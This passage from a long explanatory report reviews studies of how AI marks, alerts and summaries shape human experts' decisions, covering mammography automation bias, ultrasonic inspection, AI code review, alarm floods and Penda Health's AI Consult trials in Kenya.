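| Group that never saw boxes | 10.2% | 20.0% |
| Box around the cancer | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| Box somewhere else | 14.8% | 24.4% |
| No box on the image | 25.8% | 16.3% |

A correct box helped a great deal in both experiments. With one known cancer, the most dangerous images were those without a box. The volunteers had some reason to relax on these, because the study was designed so that about one in 190 contained a cancer, compared with one in 16 images with a box. They cleared normal images in 0.67 seconds on average when there was no box and 0.75 seconds when there was one, so even a misplaced box kept them looking longer.

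This group missed about 11.5% of the cancers when each kind of image is weighted by how often it appeared, no better than the 10.2% in the earlier group without boxes. The losses where the boxes were wrong or missing cancelled out the gain where they were right. The comparison is rough because the groups were made up of different people, and the group with boxes had to judge five times as many images with rare cancers.

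The results were different when volunteers searched for a range of masses. A misplaced box did the most harm, and on images without a box, volunteers did no worse than the group that never saw boxes. When people don't know exactly what they are looking for, they can mistake ordinary tissue inside a box for a mass. On images with no mass, volunteers reported one 47% of the time if there was a box and 32% if there wasn't. But correct boxes helped so much that volunteers probably did better overall with boxes. If the mix of boxes was the same as before, they missed about 10% of the rare cancers, half as many as the group without boxes.

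None of these volunteers were radiologists, and most of their decisions took a second or two. Radiologists spend about half a minute on a mammogram, know far more about what normal tissue looks like, and are held responsible for what they miss. The experiments show how marks can cause misses, but not how often they do so in a clinic. Warnings don't seem to be enough to prevent these misses, at least among volunteers. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, even strong warnings only reduced the effect of wrong marks.

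### Radiologists who searched less and found more

Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), studied 12 breast screening radiologists from 10 institutions, with four to 32 years of experience. The radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer, with and without software that marked suspicious regions and scored them from 1 to 100. The marks appeared only when the radiologist switched them on.

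| | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| Share of the breast looked at | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Time spent looking at the cancer | 4.4 seconds | 5.4 seconds |
| Reading time | 29.4 seconds | 30.8 seconds |

The area under the curve is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen mammogram with cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen one without. Its improvement was statistically significant, as were the two changes in where the radiologists looked. The differences in sensitivity, specificity and reading time could be due to chance, although the difference in sensitivity was close to significant (p = 0.06). That difference is about four more cancers found per radiologist, out of 75.

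The radiologists saw more of the breast than the measured share of about a tenth, because the researchers counted only the area close to the points where the eyes came to rest, and people see something of the area beyond that. With the software, radiologists covered about a seventh less of the breast and spent more time on the cancers. Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, which is fair when the software is right, because time moved from normal tissue to cancers. The averages can't show what happened to the cancers that the software failed to mark.

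*Sharper Screening* (2025) reports that error rates did not change, so the researchers could not say whether the software mainly prevented search errors, recognition errors or decision errors. In one sense, the radiologists also relied on the software too little. In an editorial quoted in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe points out that the software alone did better than the radiologists did with its help. The radiologists must therefore have overruled it in some cases where it was right.

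### Cancers that the software did not mark

Yan Chen's group at the University of Nottingham directly studied wrong and missing marks. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later, they read them again with commercial software that marked every region scoring at least 10 out of 100.

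The researchers chose the 60 mammograms so that the software would often be wrong. It correctly marked the cancer in 26 of them and missed it in 14. Of the 20 mammograms from women without cancer, it put false marks on 14 and left six unmarked.

On the 14 cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% (about ten cancers) without AI and 39% (five or six) with it. This is much better evidence of automation bias than LungIMPACT could provide, because the same readers had already found most of these cancers without AI.

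Surprisingly, the readers didn't recall more healthy women when the AI made false marks. On the 14 normal mammograms with false marks, they cleared 21% without AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram with three marks that scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall this woman when they read without AI, and two did with the marks visible. The low scores may have reassured them about places that already looked suspicious.

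Another possible explanation is that the readers had become more reluctant to recall anyone by the second round, for reasons unrelated to the software. They all read without AI first, and they recalled fewer women in both groups of mammograms, those with unmarked cancers and those with false marks. A stronger design would have had half the readers start with AI. Still, a general shift would have to be very large to account for a 32-point fall in sensitivity, and the software is the more likely cause of most of it.

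The eye tracking adds less than the headlines suggest. On the unmarked cancers, the readers' eyes came to rest 0.44 times a second with AI and 0.47 times without it, a fall of about 6%, while the number of cancers they found fell by nearly half. The readers could have shifted their attention away from the cancer while moving their eyes almost as often, but the rates can't show whether they did. Many may instead have looked at the cancer and decided a doubtful case by the lack of a mark. Alberdi and colleagues' third route to an omission error, in which people need stronger signs to act without a prompt, would produce this result. Telling readers to search the whole image would not help much if they had already seen the cancer and dismissed it.

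*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) lists limits that the researchers acknowledge, including the small number of normal mammograms without marks, the single brand of software, and readers who had little experience of using AI. The case mix matters even more for anyone applying the figures. Two-thirds of the women had cancer, compared with fewer than 1% in a screening programme, and the software was wrong on almost half of the mammograms. Readers who noticed the errors may have trusted the software less than they would trust a good system at work. But they may also have taken less care than they would at work, because no patient's health depended on their answers.

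### Weighing the gains against the losses

Gommers and colleagues measured the average effect of marks, and Taib and colleagues measured the effect where marks were missing. To connect the two with a rough calculation, suppose that readers' sensitivity falls by 32 percentage points on the cancers that the software misses. The last column shows how much sensitivity must rise on the marked cancers for readers to find the same total number.

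| Share of cancers the software misses | Rise needed on marked cancers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6 points |
| 20% | 8 points |
| 35%, as in the Nottingham test set | 17 points |

An accurate detector can therefore do good overall while causing a serious loss among the cancers it misses. The Gommers study's result is what one would expect from software that misses few cancers. However, if people rely more on a better detector, the 32-point fall could be larger for the few cancers it leaves unmarked.

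Taib and colleagues recommend that software makers concentrate on reducing missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false marks. They also warn against adding more marks, since the median reading time was 25 seconds for mammograms without marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more. Lowering the threshold leaves fewer cancers unmarked only by adding marks, so makers would need a better detector to achieve both aims. If each mark takes about two seconds, the 1,800 extra false marks in the invented example would take a radiologist about an hour. That seems worthwhile for three more marked cancers, provided the radiologist keeps taking the marks seriously after dismissing hundreds of them.

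Marks don't always narrow the search, either. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (2026), Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes that simulated an AI system. When the boxes were correct, the radiologists reached the abnormality 1.3 seconds sooner, spent 4.9 seconds longer on the whole X-ray, and covered about ten percentage points more of the lungs. They seem to have found the marked spot quickly and then kept searching. But everyone read with the boxes first, so familiarity with the X-rays may explain part of the shorter second reading. Matsumoto and colleagues analysed eye movements only for correct boxes, so it's unclear whether people also search more widely when a box is missing.

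The three radiologists differed greatly in how much they followed the boxes. The table shows how many of the 12 X-rays in each group each of them read correctly.

| Radiologist's experience | Unmarked abnormality, with boxes on | Same X-rays without boxes | Normal X-ray with a false box | Same X-rays without boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 years | 8 | 7 | 11 | 12 |
| 5 years | 2 | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| 1 year | 7 | 5 | 10 | 12 |

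The radiologist with five years' experience lost six of eight detections when the software gave no box, and accepted eight of the twelve false boxes. This radiologist was also the fastest reader, taking a median of about five seconds on the correctly marked X-rays. The other two found slightly more of the unmarked abnormalities with the boxes switched on. With three readers and 12 X-rays in each group, the sample is too small to estimate how common each pattern is. But the results suggest that an average can hide one reader who has largely stopped checking, even though all three knew that the boxes had a sensitivity and specificity of only 80%.

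### Narrow tasks without marks

Perhaps people miss things whenever they have a narrow task, and marks are not to blame. There is good evidence for part of this. Stempniak, in *'Inattentional blindness' may cause radiologists to miss obvious abnormalities in diagnostic images*, reports an experiment in which 50 physicians searched chest CT scans for lung cancer without any software marks. Two-thirds of them missed a sizeable breast mass in the same scan, and a third missed an abnormal lymph node. When the researchers asked radiologists to report a broader range of abnormalities, only 3% missed the mass and 10% missed the lymph node. Experienced radiologists seemed to have the same problem as their juniors.

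Narrow instructions can therefore cause misses at least as dramatic as any in the studies of marks. But they don't explain the Nottingham result, because the readers had the same task in both rounds and the unmarked abnormalities were the cancers they were looking for.

The two effects probably add up in practice. A lung nodule detector won't mark a breast mass, however obvious, and every mark it does make prompts the radiologist to think about nodules. The radiologist may then take an unmarked scan to mean "nothing wrong" instead of "no nodules found". This mistake becomes easier to make as hospitals add detectors for more conditions, because it gets harder to remember which conditions none of them covers.

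### All-or-nothing and graded marks

A plain box looks the same whether the software's score was just above the threshold or close to the maximum. A graded mark shows the score as a number or a colour. A heat map colours the whole image, so it can also show areas that scored too low to get a box.

Psychologists have compared these forms in the laboratory. Volunteers judged whether one of six patches of coloured dots was a target, with help from simulated software that had its own information about the patches. Some versions ringed only the suspicious patches, and others ringed every patch in a colour that showed how suspicious it was. The volunteers were somewhat more accurate with graded rings, although the advantage was weaker in an experiment that included rare targets. Grading only the patches above a threshold worked nearly as well as grading them all, so designers could add scores to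 existing boxes without covering the image in colour. But the experiments had 15 or fewer participants each, and patches of dots are very different from images of breasts or welds.

The researchers also varied the threshold for plain rings. One setting marked 80% of targets and 5% of other patches, and the other marked 95% and 20%. The change made no measurable difference to the volunteers' accuracy, though only a fairly large effect would have shown up among 12 people.

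Both mammography studies already used graded marks. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers explains that a low score probably reassured radiologists and let them move faster through clearly normal cases, while a high score made them look again. Graded output should work this way, but it only helps readers judge the regions that are marked. The Nottingham readers also had scores and still missed most of the unmarked cancers, because they saw no score for regions below the threshold.

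People also have to understand what the score means. Pesapane warns in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a score of 87 does not mean an 87% chance of cancer. Most makers choose a scale that ranks regions from less to more suspicious, and the probability of cancer at a given score depends on how common cancer is among the women screened. In the invented example, even the stricter detector makes about 13 false marks for each correct one. A radiologist who reads the score as a probability would recall far too many women, and one who has learned that high scores are usually false alarms might recall too few.

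### Ultrasonic inspection

Engineers use non-destructive testing to look for defects inside a part without damaging it. Ultrasonic inspection is the usual method for the carbon-fibre parts of aircraft. Tunukovic, McKnight and colleagues (2025), in *Human-machine collaborative automation strategies for ultrasonic phased array data analysis*, describe how it works in the aerospace industry today:

1. A robot moves the probe over the part. For the wing cover of a mid-sized airliner this takes about 40 minutes.
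2. Software filters the signals and selects the stretch of each echo that comes from the depths of interest.
3. An inspector looks at a map of the part from above, which shows the strongest echo at each point.
4. Where an echo looks too strong or too large, the inspector opens cross-sections of the part at that place.
5. The inspector measures and classifies any defect and writes the report.

Reading the data takes about as long as the scan if the part is sound, and an hour or more longer if it isn't.

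The software in the second step can remove evidence of a defect before anyone makes a mark. When it removes the strong echoes from the front and back surfaces of the part, it can also remove the echo of a defect close to either surface. That defect will not appear on the map, so neither the inspector nor a detector that uses the map can find it there. They would have to go back to the cross-sections, but the inspector normally opens those only where the map shows something suspicious, so the map in effect already marks where to look.

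Tunukovic and colleagues tested three levels of automation on two carbon-fibre parts with 36 artificial defects. At the lowest level, AI suggested places to check on a map of the part, and the inspector did the rest. At the highest, several models examined the map, the cross-sections and the full three-dimensional data while the inspector supervised. The combined system found all 36 defects and analysed one part in 94 seconds and the other in 57. Using several models instead of one raised the F1 score, which combines the share of defects found with the share of marks that are correct, by up to 17.2%.

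Models that examine different views of the same data could solve the problem of the filtered map, since a defect missing from one view may show up in another. But the test covered only two parts with artificial defects, and real defects are less regular. The researchers measured what the software found and how fast, but not how inspectors behave when they supervise it. An inspector may find it hard to justify spending an hour on the data when the software has produced results to approve in 57 seconds.

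### Inspectors who check sizes

For an engineer, the outline of a mark can matter as much as its position. Tunukovic and colleagues report that the largest acceptable separation between carbon-fibre layers ranges from 60 to 500 square millimetres, depending on where it is on the aircraft. If software finds such a flaw but underestimates its size, a dangerous part can pass inspection even though the defect is marked.

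In *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, Bertović (2016) studied how people use an automated aid that finds and measures defects. Telling some participants that the aid was highly reliable did not change how they judged its performance. Participants accepted some of the aid's wrong results and rejected some of its correct ones, so their checks made defect sizing less reliable overall. Bertović links the accepted errors to a failure to verify the aid's results and a reluctance to take risks. She suspects that people rejected correct results partly because they misunderstood the task.

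Bertović's experiment on checking a colleague's work shows more precisely which errors people catch. She gave 55 people, most of them trainees, 20 ultrasonic images with 37 defect signals to find and measure. Each image came with marks and a written report, supposedly from another inspector. She had planted 13 errors in these: three missing signals, eight wrong sizes and two false alarms. Half of the participants read that the other inspector had years of experience.

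That information made no difference. The participants removed most of the false alarms and found some of the missing signals, but on average they made as many sizing errors as the report they were checking. They could catch a false alarm just by looking at the marked place, but they had to repeat the measurement to catch a wrong size, and a plausible outline gives little reason to do that. The task itself was part of the difficulty, because people who worked alone on the same images also got five or six sizes wrong.

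These marks came from an imaginary person, not software, and there were more than a third as many errors as signals, far more than a competent inspector would make. The participants noticed, and on average they rated their own work above their partner's. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how people check a colleague or a program that is nearly always right. It suggests that tests of a reviewer with seeded errors should include wrong sizes as well as missing marks, because a reviewer can do well on one and badly on the other.

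### AI comments on code

Software engineers usually read each other's changes to a program before accepting them. An AI comment on a line of code is a mark with an explanation, and it can direct attention as a box does. Tufano and colleagues tested this in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2025) by asking 29 experts to review programs with and without an automatically generated review. They recorded more than 50 hours of the experts' work.

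The reviewers considered most of the AI's comments valid. They concentrated on the places it had pointed out and searched less elsewhere. Those who started from its review reported more minor problems than those who worked alone, but not a larger number of serious ones. They didn't save time and weren't more confident in their reviews.

The reviewers found more problems and agreed with most of what the AI had found, but their reviews were no better at identifying serious faults. A company that counted comments without separating minor faults from serious ones would consider this a success. Language models have improved greatly since the experiment, and a current one would probably point out more of the serious faults. The narrower search is more likely to persist, because better comments give reviewers even less reason to look elsewhere.

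Looking elsewhere also takes more effort in code than in an image. A radiologist can still see the rest of the mammogram around a marked box, whereas a programmer may have to open another file to see what a changed line affects. Some serious faults are omissions. If a change omits a permission check, the reviewer has to know that the check should be there. A language model can comment on an omission, but it must attach the comment to an existing line. If it makes no comment, nothing on the screen shows the reviewer where the check should have been.

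## Alerts and alarms

An alert, which engineers usually call an alarm, interrupts whatever the expert is doing, whereas a radiologist can leave a mark on an image until they are ready to look at it. A useful alert gets a nurse to a patient, or an operator to a valve, in time to prevent harm, but a useless one takes just as long to read and makes people more likely to ignore the next.

### From a score to an interruption

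Monitoring software typically raises an alert like this:

1. It takes new measurements, such as a patient's pulse or the pressure in a tank, and may combine them into a score.
2. It compares the score or measurement with a threshold.
3. If the value has crossed the threshold, it checks how long the value has stayed there and whether the same alert is already active.
4. It sounds a tone, lights up a message, or opens a window that the person has to close.

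If an alarm sounds as soon as a reading crosses the threshold, a reading that hovers around the threshold could set it off dozens of times an hour. Requiring the reading to stay past the threshold for a while prevents this, but it also delays every genuine alarm.

Suppose a hospital uses software to watch 1,000 patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Prevalence is 2%, sensitivity 80% and specificity 90%. The software raises an alert for 16 of the 20 patients with sepsis and for 98 of the 980 without it. Only 16 of the 114 alerts, or 14%, are correct, because patients without sepsis far outnumber those with it.

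The other 886 patients set off no alert, and four of them have sepsis. The lack of an alert therefore lowers the chance of sepsis from one in 50 to about one in 220, but that is an average over everyone without an alert. A nurse who has examined a patient might think there is a 30% chance of sepsis. If the software's errors are unrelated to what the nurse noticed, the lack of an alert should lower that estimate only to about 9%, which is still more than four times the average for the ward. A nurse who assumes that patients without an alert don't have sepsis would give this patient the lowest priority.

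The hospital can move the threshold. The table assumes that the scores of patients with and without sepsis follow bell curves of equal width.

| Sensitivity | Correct alerts | Missed patients | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8 | 12 | 9 | 47% |
| 60% | 12 | 8 | 30 | 29% |
| 80% | 16 | 4 | 98 | 14% |
| 90% | 18 | 2 | 196 | 8% |

As sensitivity rises, each extra patient found comes with more false alerts. Raising sensitivity from 40% to 60% adds about five false alerts for each extra patient found, and raising it from 80% to 90% adds 49.

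A more sensitive setting can find fewer patients if staff don't have time to investigate every alert. If each alert takes five minutes and the staff have ten hours in total, they can investigate 120 alerts. At 80% sensitivity, they can investigate all 114 alerts and find 16 patients. At 90%, there are 214 alerts, and if the staff pick 120 of them at random, they will find about ten patients. The best threshold therefore depends on how many people are available to respond, which the software's accuracy figures don't include.

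### Alarm floods

The sepsis example treats alerts as unrelated. In a chemical plant they often arrive together, because pipes connect the equipment. If a pump fails, the pressure drops in one vessel, the temperature rises in another, and each reading sets off its own alarm as it leaves its normal range. All of these alarms are correct, but most report consequences of the same fault, and the operator has to work out which one points to the cause. Engineers often call it an alarm flood when one operator receives more than ten alarms in ten minutes.

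On 24 July 1994, an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. An electrical storm had upset the plant that morning. Later, a valve that the control system showed as open was in fact closed, and liquid built up in a vessel behind it. In the eleven minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, one every two to three seconds. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that there had been too many alarms, that the company had prioritised them poorly, and that the displays did not help the operators understand what was happening.

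The current international standard is the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC)'s *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022). It covers every alarm that reaches an operator through the control system, including those from separate safety systems. Its American counterpart, the International Society of Automation (ISA)'s *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), is meant to reduce overload by setting criteria for meaningful alarms that an operator can act on. Both standards treat alarm management as a continuous cycle of design, operation and review, an approach the IEC adopted from ISA.

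One part of the cycle is rationalisation, in which a team asks of each alarm what the operator should do about it, how quickly, and what would happen otherwise. A signal that requires no action from the operator should not be an alarm. For the remaining alarms, the answers determine priority. A low-priority alarm stays on the screen, so the operator can return to it if it turns out to have been the first sign of the fault.

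### Experiments in a simulated formaldehyde plant

Researchers in Italy, Ireland and elsewhere tested prioritised alarms and other aids on a simulator of a plant that makes formaldehyde. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) compared four groups of 23 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering. The 92 participants each went through three faults:

- The automatic pressure control on a tank fails, and the operator has to set the flow of nitrogen by hand.
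- The tank's main nitrogen supply fails. The operator has to switch to a backup that starts slowly, and reduce the pump's power in the meantime.
- The cooling system fails and causes an alarm flood. Only a worker out in the plant can repair it, so the operator has to keep the reactor from overheating until the 18 minutes are up.

The first group had unprioritised alarms and procedures on paper. The second had prioritised alarms, the third also had its procedures on screen, and the fourth also had advice from an AI system.

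*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI system that advises control room operators. A probability model based on the physics of the plant identifies the fault and recommends a range for a setting, such as a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour. A second program, trained by trial and error on a simulator, suggests an exact value, such as 5.6. The operator sees that value only if it falls within the recommended range. The advice can appear before any alarm sounds, and a button blinks when the advice changes.

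Prioritising the alarms made little difference with the first two faults, presumably because there were few alarms to sort. During the flood of alarms, significantly fewer people with prioritised alarms let the reactor overheat, and they kept its temperature under control for longer. Amazu and colleagues ran about 30 tests comparing these two groups, so one or two would probably look significant by chance. But several results from the flood favour prioritisation, and that is where it should help most. Moving the procedures from paper to the screen had little effect, apart from a faster response to the first fault.

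The AI advice had nearly the opposite pattern. With the first two faults, people who had the advice reacted sooner, restored the pressure faster and set off fewer alarms than people with the same alarms and screen procedures but no AI. During the flood, the only significant difference was that the group with AI advice acknowledged more alarms.

Amazu and colleagues also fitted two statistical models to the results. The table shows each model's estimate of the chance that a person got through the flood without overheating the reactor.

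| Alarms | Procedures | AI advice | Bayesian network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not prioritised | Paper | No | 22% | 31% |
| Prioritised | Paper | No | 52% | 38% |
| Prioritised | Screen | No | 36% | 43% |
| Prioritised | Screen | Yes | 31% | 45% |

Both models rank the first group worst, but they rank the other three in opposite orders. The logistic regression seems to have treated the group as a number from 1 to 4. It would then have fitted a steady trend from the first group to the last, so it could not have shown that the second group did best. The direct comparisons showed no significant difference in failures between the second and third groups or between the third and fourth. The experiment therefore supports prioritising alarms during an alarm flood, but it doesn't show whether AI advice helps or harms operators who already have prioritised alarms.

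In *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) report that people with prioritised alarms and paper procedures rated their procedures slightly higher than the other groups did. Only this group rated the alarm prioritisation the same across all three faults.

### Predicting which operators will fail

In both models, the best predictors of failure were the type of fault and the number of alarms. The number of plant displays a person opened and their response time also helped predict failure. In the logistic regression, people who opened more displays were less likely to fail. Including how soon a person first acted did not improve either model.

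The Bayesian network classified 89.5% of the runs correctly, a considerable improvement on the 72% or so that always predicting success would have achieved. It can't yet serve as an early warning, because Amazu and colleagues counted alarms over the whole run, and an operator who is losing control of a plant sets off more alarms. Control room staff would need the prediction after three minutes rather than eighteen.

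*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) reports 95.8% accuracy for a different model that is meant to track the plant and the operator in real time. The study had only 47 participants, so the model still needs testing on other operators and on faults that were not in its training data.

### Workload and awareness of the plant

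An operator who follows good advice may solve a problem without understanding it. To test this, Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared 23 people who had only on-screen procedures with 25 who also had the AI advice. They measured awareness of the plant's state with a questionnaire after each fault and with questions about monitoring, planning and intervention while people were working.

The questionnaire showed no significant difference, but the AI group scored lower overall on the questions asked during the task. The researchers suggest that people relied too much on the AI's advice. This is plausible, and eye tracking by Abbas and colleagues showed that people with the AI looked more at its suggestions than at the procedures during a critical alarm.

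However, Abbas and colleagues found that awareness scores were higher in runs with more alarms, and that these runs tended to end worse. People with the AI triggered fewer alarms, so they may have scored lower partly because less was going wrong. The people who accepted the AI's suggestions most often also had higher awareness scores, which would be surprising if following advice made people stop paying attention. A fairer test would be to remove the AI during a new fault and compare how well each group copes.

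The evidence on workload is weaker than the summaries of these experiments suggest. Mietkiewicz and colleagues write that the AI reduced workload, but the overall workload score did not differ significantly between the groups. People with the AI were less frustrated and had a slightly lower heart rate, though the heart rate difference was of borderline significance. Nearly all the participants were students, and experienced operators might rely on the advice less. Abbas and colleagues looked closely at a few people in the AI group and noticed that those who knew the industry better tended to prefer the written procedures. One of these people ignored the AI, failed, and still gave it a high trust score.

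### Green, yellow and red in Kenyan clinics

AI Consult brings alerts of this kind into ordinary medical care. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, built it into its patient records. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. When an officer finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o reads the entries so far and returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

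*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and the first large study. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of visits without knowing whether the clinician had seen any alerts. The last two columns show how often they found an important error, by the colour of the visit's final signal.

| Signal | What the clinician sees | Diagnostic error | Treatment error |
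|---|---|---|---|
| Green: no concerns | A tick | 21% | 34% |
| Yellow: moderate concerns | A bell that the clinician can open or ignore | 35% | 54% |
| Red: safety-critical | A window that the clinician has to acknowledge | 46% | 68% |

The colours carry some information about errors in diagnosis and treatment, but the physicians still found a treatment error in a third of the visits that ended on green. The colours did not indicate errors in the choice of diagnostic tests, which occurred in about 30% of visits whatever the signal. Some of these errors may be differences of opinion, because two physicians who reviewed the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

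Penda added the tick because early users saw nothing when the software found no problems, and waited in case an alert was still coming. The tick solved that problem by giving users a visible all-clear, but this is easier to mistake for a guarantee than a blank screen.

A language model has no single number that controls when it raises an alert, so Penda set the thresholds by writing examples of each alert colour into the model's instructions. Missing vital signs had to produce a red alert. At first, gaps in the patient's history did too, which gave clinicians too many alerts. These alerts were medically reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required much longer notes, so Penda relaxed the rule.

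Timing was just as important. Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and felt awkward taking it back.

### The first study of AI Consult

Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians from late January to mid-April 2025. Korom and colleagues give the total as 39,849 visits, although the two groups add up to 39,579. In the main period, from March onwards, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. By the study's figures, treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to about 49%.

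The physicians judged only what the clinicians had written down. OpenAI also funded the study, and its staff took part in the analysis. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference was not significant, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data.

The alerts had little effect by themselves. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the others, and showed each clinician how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The effect on treatment errors became statistically significant only after these changes.

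### Dismissed alerts

Penda tracked what it called the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last signal for any part of the record was red. It also ran the software invisibly for clinicians without access, so it knew which alerts they would have received. At the start, both groups left 35% to 40% of visits in red, even though clinicians in the AI group had to acknowledge every red alert. A click on "acknowledge" is therefore weak evidence that a clinician acted on the alert. After the coaching, the rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other.

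Without the invisible alerts, Penda would have had only the first group's rate and couldn't have told how many of the problems clinicians would have fixed anyway. Even with the comparison, the rate doesn't show why clinicians left alerts unresolved. Korom and colleagues point out that clinicians may not have seen an alert, may not have read it, or may have read it and disagreed. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had collected the medicine, so the alert came too late to help.

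A high override rate can't show whether the alerts or the clinicians are at fault. In the sepsis example, a perfect doctor would act on the 16 correct alerts and dismiss the 98 false ones, an override rate of 86%. A careless doctor who acted on 16 alerts picked at random would have the same rate but would treat only about two of the 16 patients with sepsis. A hospital that tried to lower the rate could make care worse by pressing the first doctor to act on false alerts, or by raising the alert threshold until the software missed more patients.

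To tell the two doctors apart, someone has to judge the alerts as well as the responses. In a later randomised trial of AI Consult, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, six experienced Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of cases and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%.

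| Clinician's response | Alerts | Response justified | Response not justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 | 15 |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 | 487 |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 | 214 |

The override rate is 23% if only complete dismissals count as overrides and 81% if advice that clinicians followed in part also counts. Rates from different hospitals are therefore hard to compare unless the hospitals define an override the same way.

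In this case, most of the problem seems to lie in the clinicians' response, not in the alerts. But the physicians worked from the records, and a clinician may have known that a patient couldn't pay for a test or had refused it. The physicians also saw the AI's advice when they judged the clinician, so it may have influenced them. Advice can also be appropriate but not important enough to justify an interruption.

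### Better decisions without better outcomes

The trial ran in 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025, with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers. Agweyu and colleagues randomised officers rather than patients because officers would still know what the tool had taught them when they saw their next patient. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription.

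Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the clinics contributed different shares of the two groups. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group and 9% of the control group. Neither the unadjusted nor the adjusted result is good evidence that AI affected treatment failure.

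Reviewers rated 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the notes and the treatment plan were each about 70% higher with the AI tool. The reviewers did not know which clinicians had used the tool, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

One likely reason for the gap is that few mistakes in primary care lead to treatment failure within two weeks. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, notes in the university's statement that many of these patients have conditions that clear up without treatment. The earlier study implies about 72 fewer visits with a treatment error per 1,000. If one in 50 of those errors would have caused a treatment failure, the tool would prevent 1.4 failures per 1,000 patients. A trial would need roughly 150,000 patients in each group to detect that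 reliably. Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to detect a fall in the treatment failure rate from 2% to 1%, and their estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a small but worthwhile benefit is still possible.

The records may also have improved more than the care. Clinicians could copy the AI's suggestions into their notes, so a reviewer may sometimes have rated the AI's wording rather than the care the patient received. The trial's measures of specific actions support this suspicion. The tool made no significant difference to the correct use of antibiotics in patients with a fever, to malaria prescriptions, or to the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure. Clinicians did change some prescriptions, as spending on antibiotics shows. It fell by about 15 US cents per patient, while running the model cost 4 cents.

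The control group may also have performed unusually well. Penda already audited its clinicians regularly, and officers from both groups worked in the same buildings and could share what they had learned. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, so unless it kept the same groups, some officers in the control group had just spent eleven weeks using AI Consult. Korom and colleagues had found that clinicians learned from the tool, with the share of visits with a red alert at the first check falling from 45% to 35% among those who used it. Officers who kept those habits in the control group would make the tool look less useful than it was.

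Agweyu and colleagues found no sign that the tool harmed patients, although the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. A 14-day trial would also miss most of the benefit of finding high blood pressure or diabetes early.

Newer models are much better than GPT-4o and would probably catch more of the errors in visits that ended on green. They would help less with the red alerts, where the advice was already mostly good and clinicians followed it fully only a fifth of the time.

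## Summaries and omitted context

Penda's clinicians received alerts about notes they had just written. More often, a doctor or engineer takes over a case with a record that other people wrote and that is too long to read. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that clinical notes became 60% longer in a decade. A language model can condense such a record into a page in under a minute, but the reader then depends on what the model kept.

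### From a long record to a page

Summarising software typically works like this:

1. It retrieves documents, such as a patient's clinic letters or a machine's inspection reports and log entries.
2. It selects the facts that seem to matter.
3. It rewrites them as a short text, merging repeated statements and dropping detail.
4. It displays the text, sometimes with links or folded sections that the reader can open.

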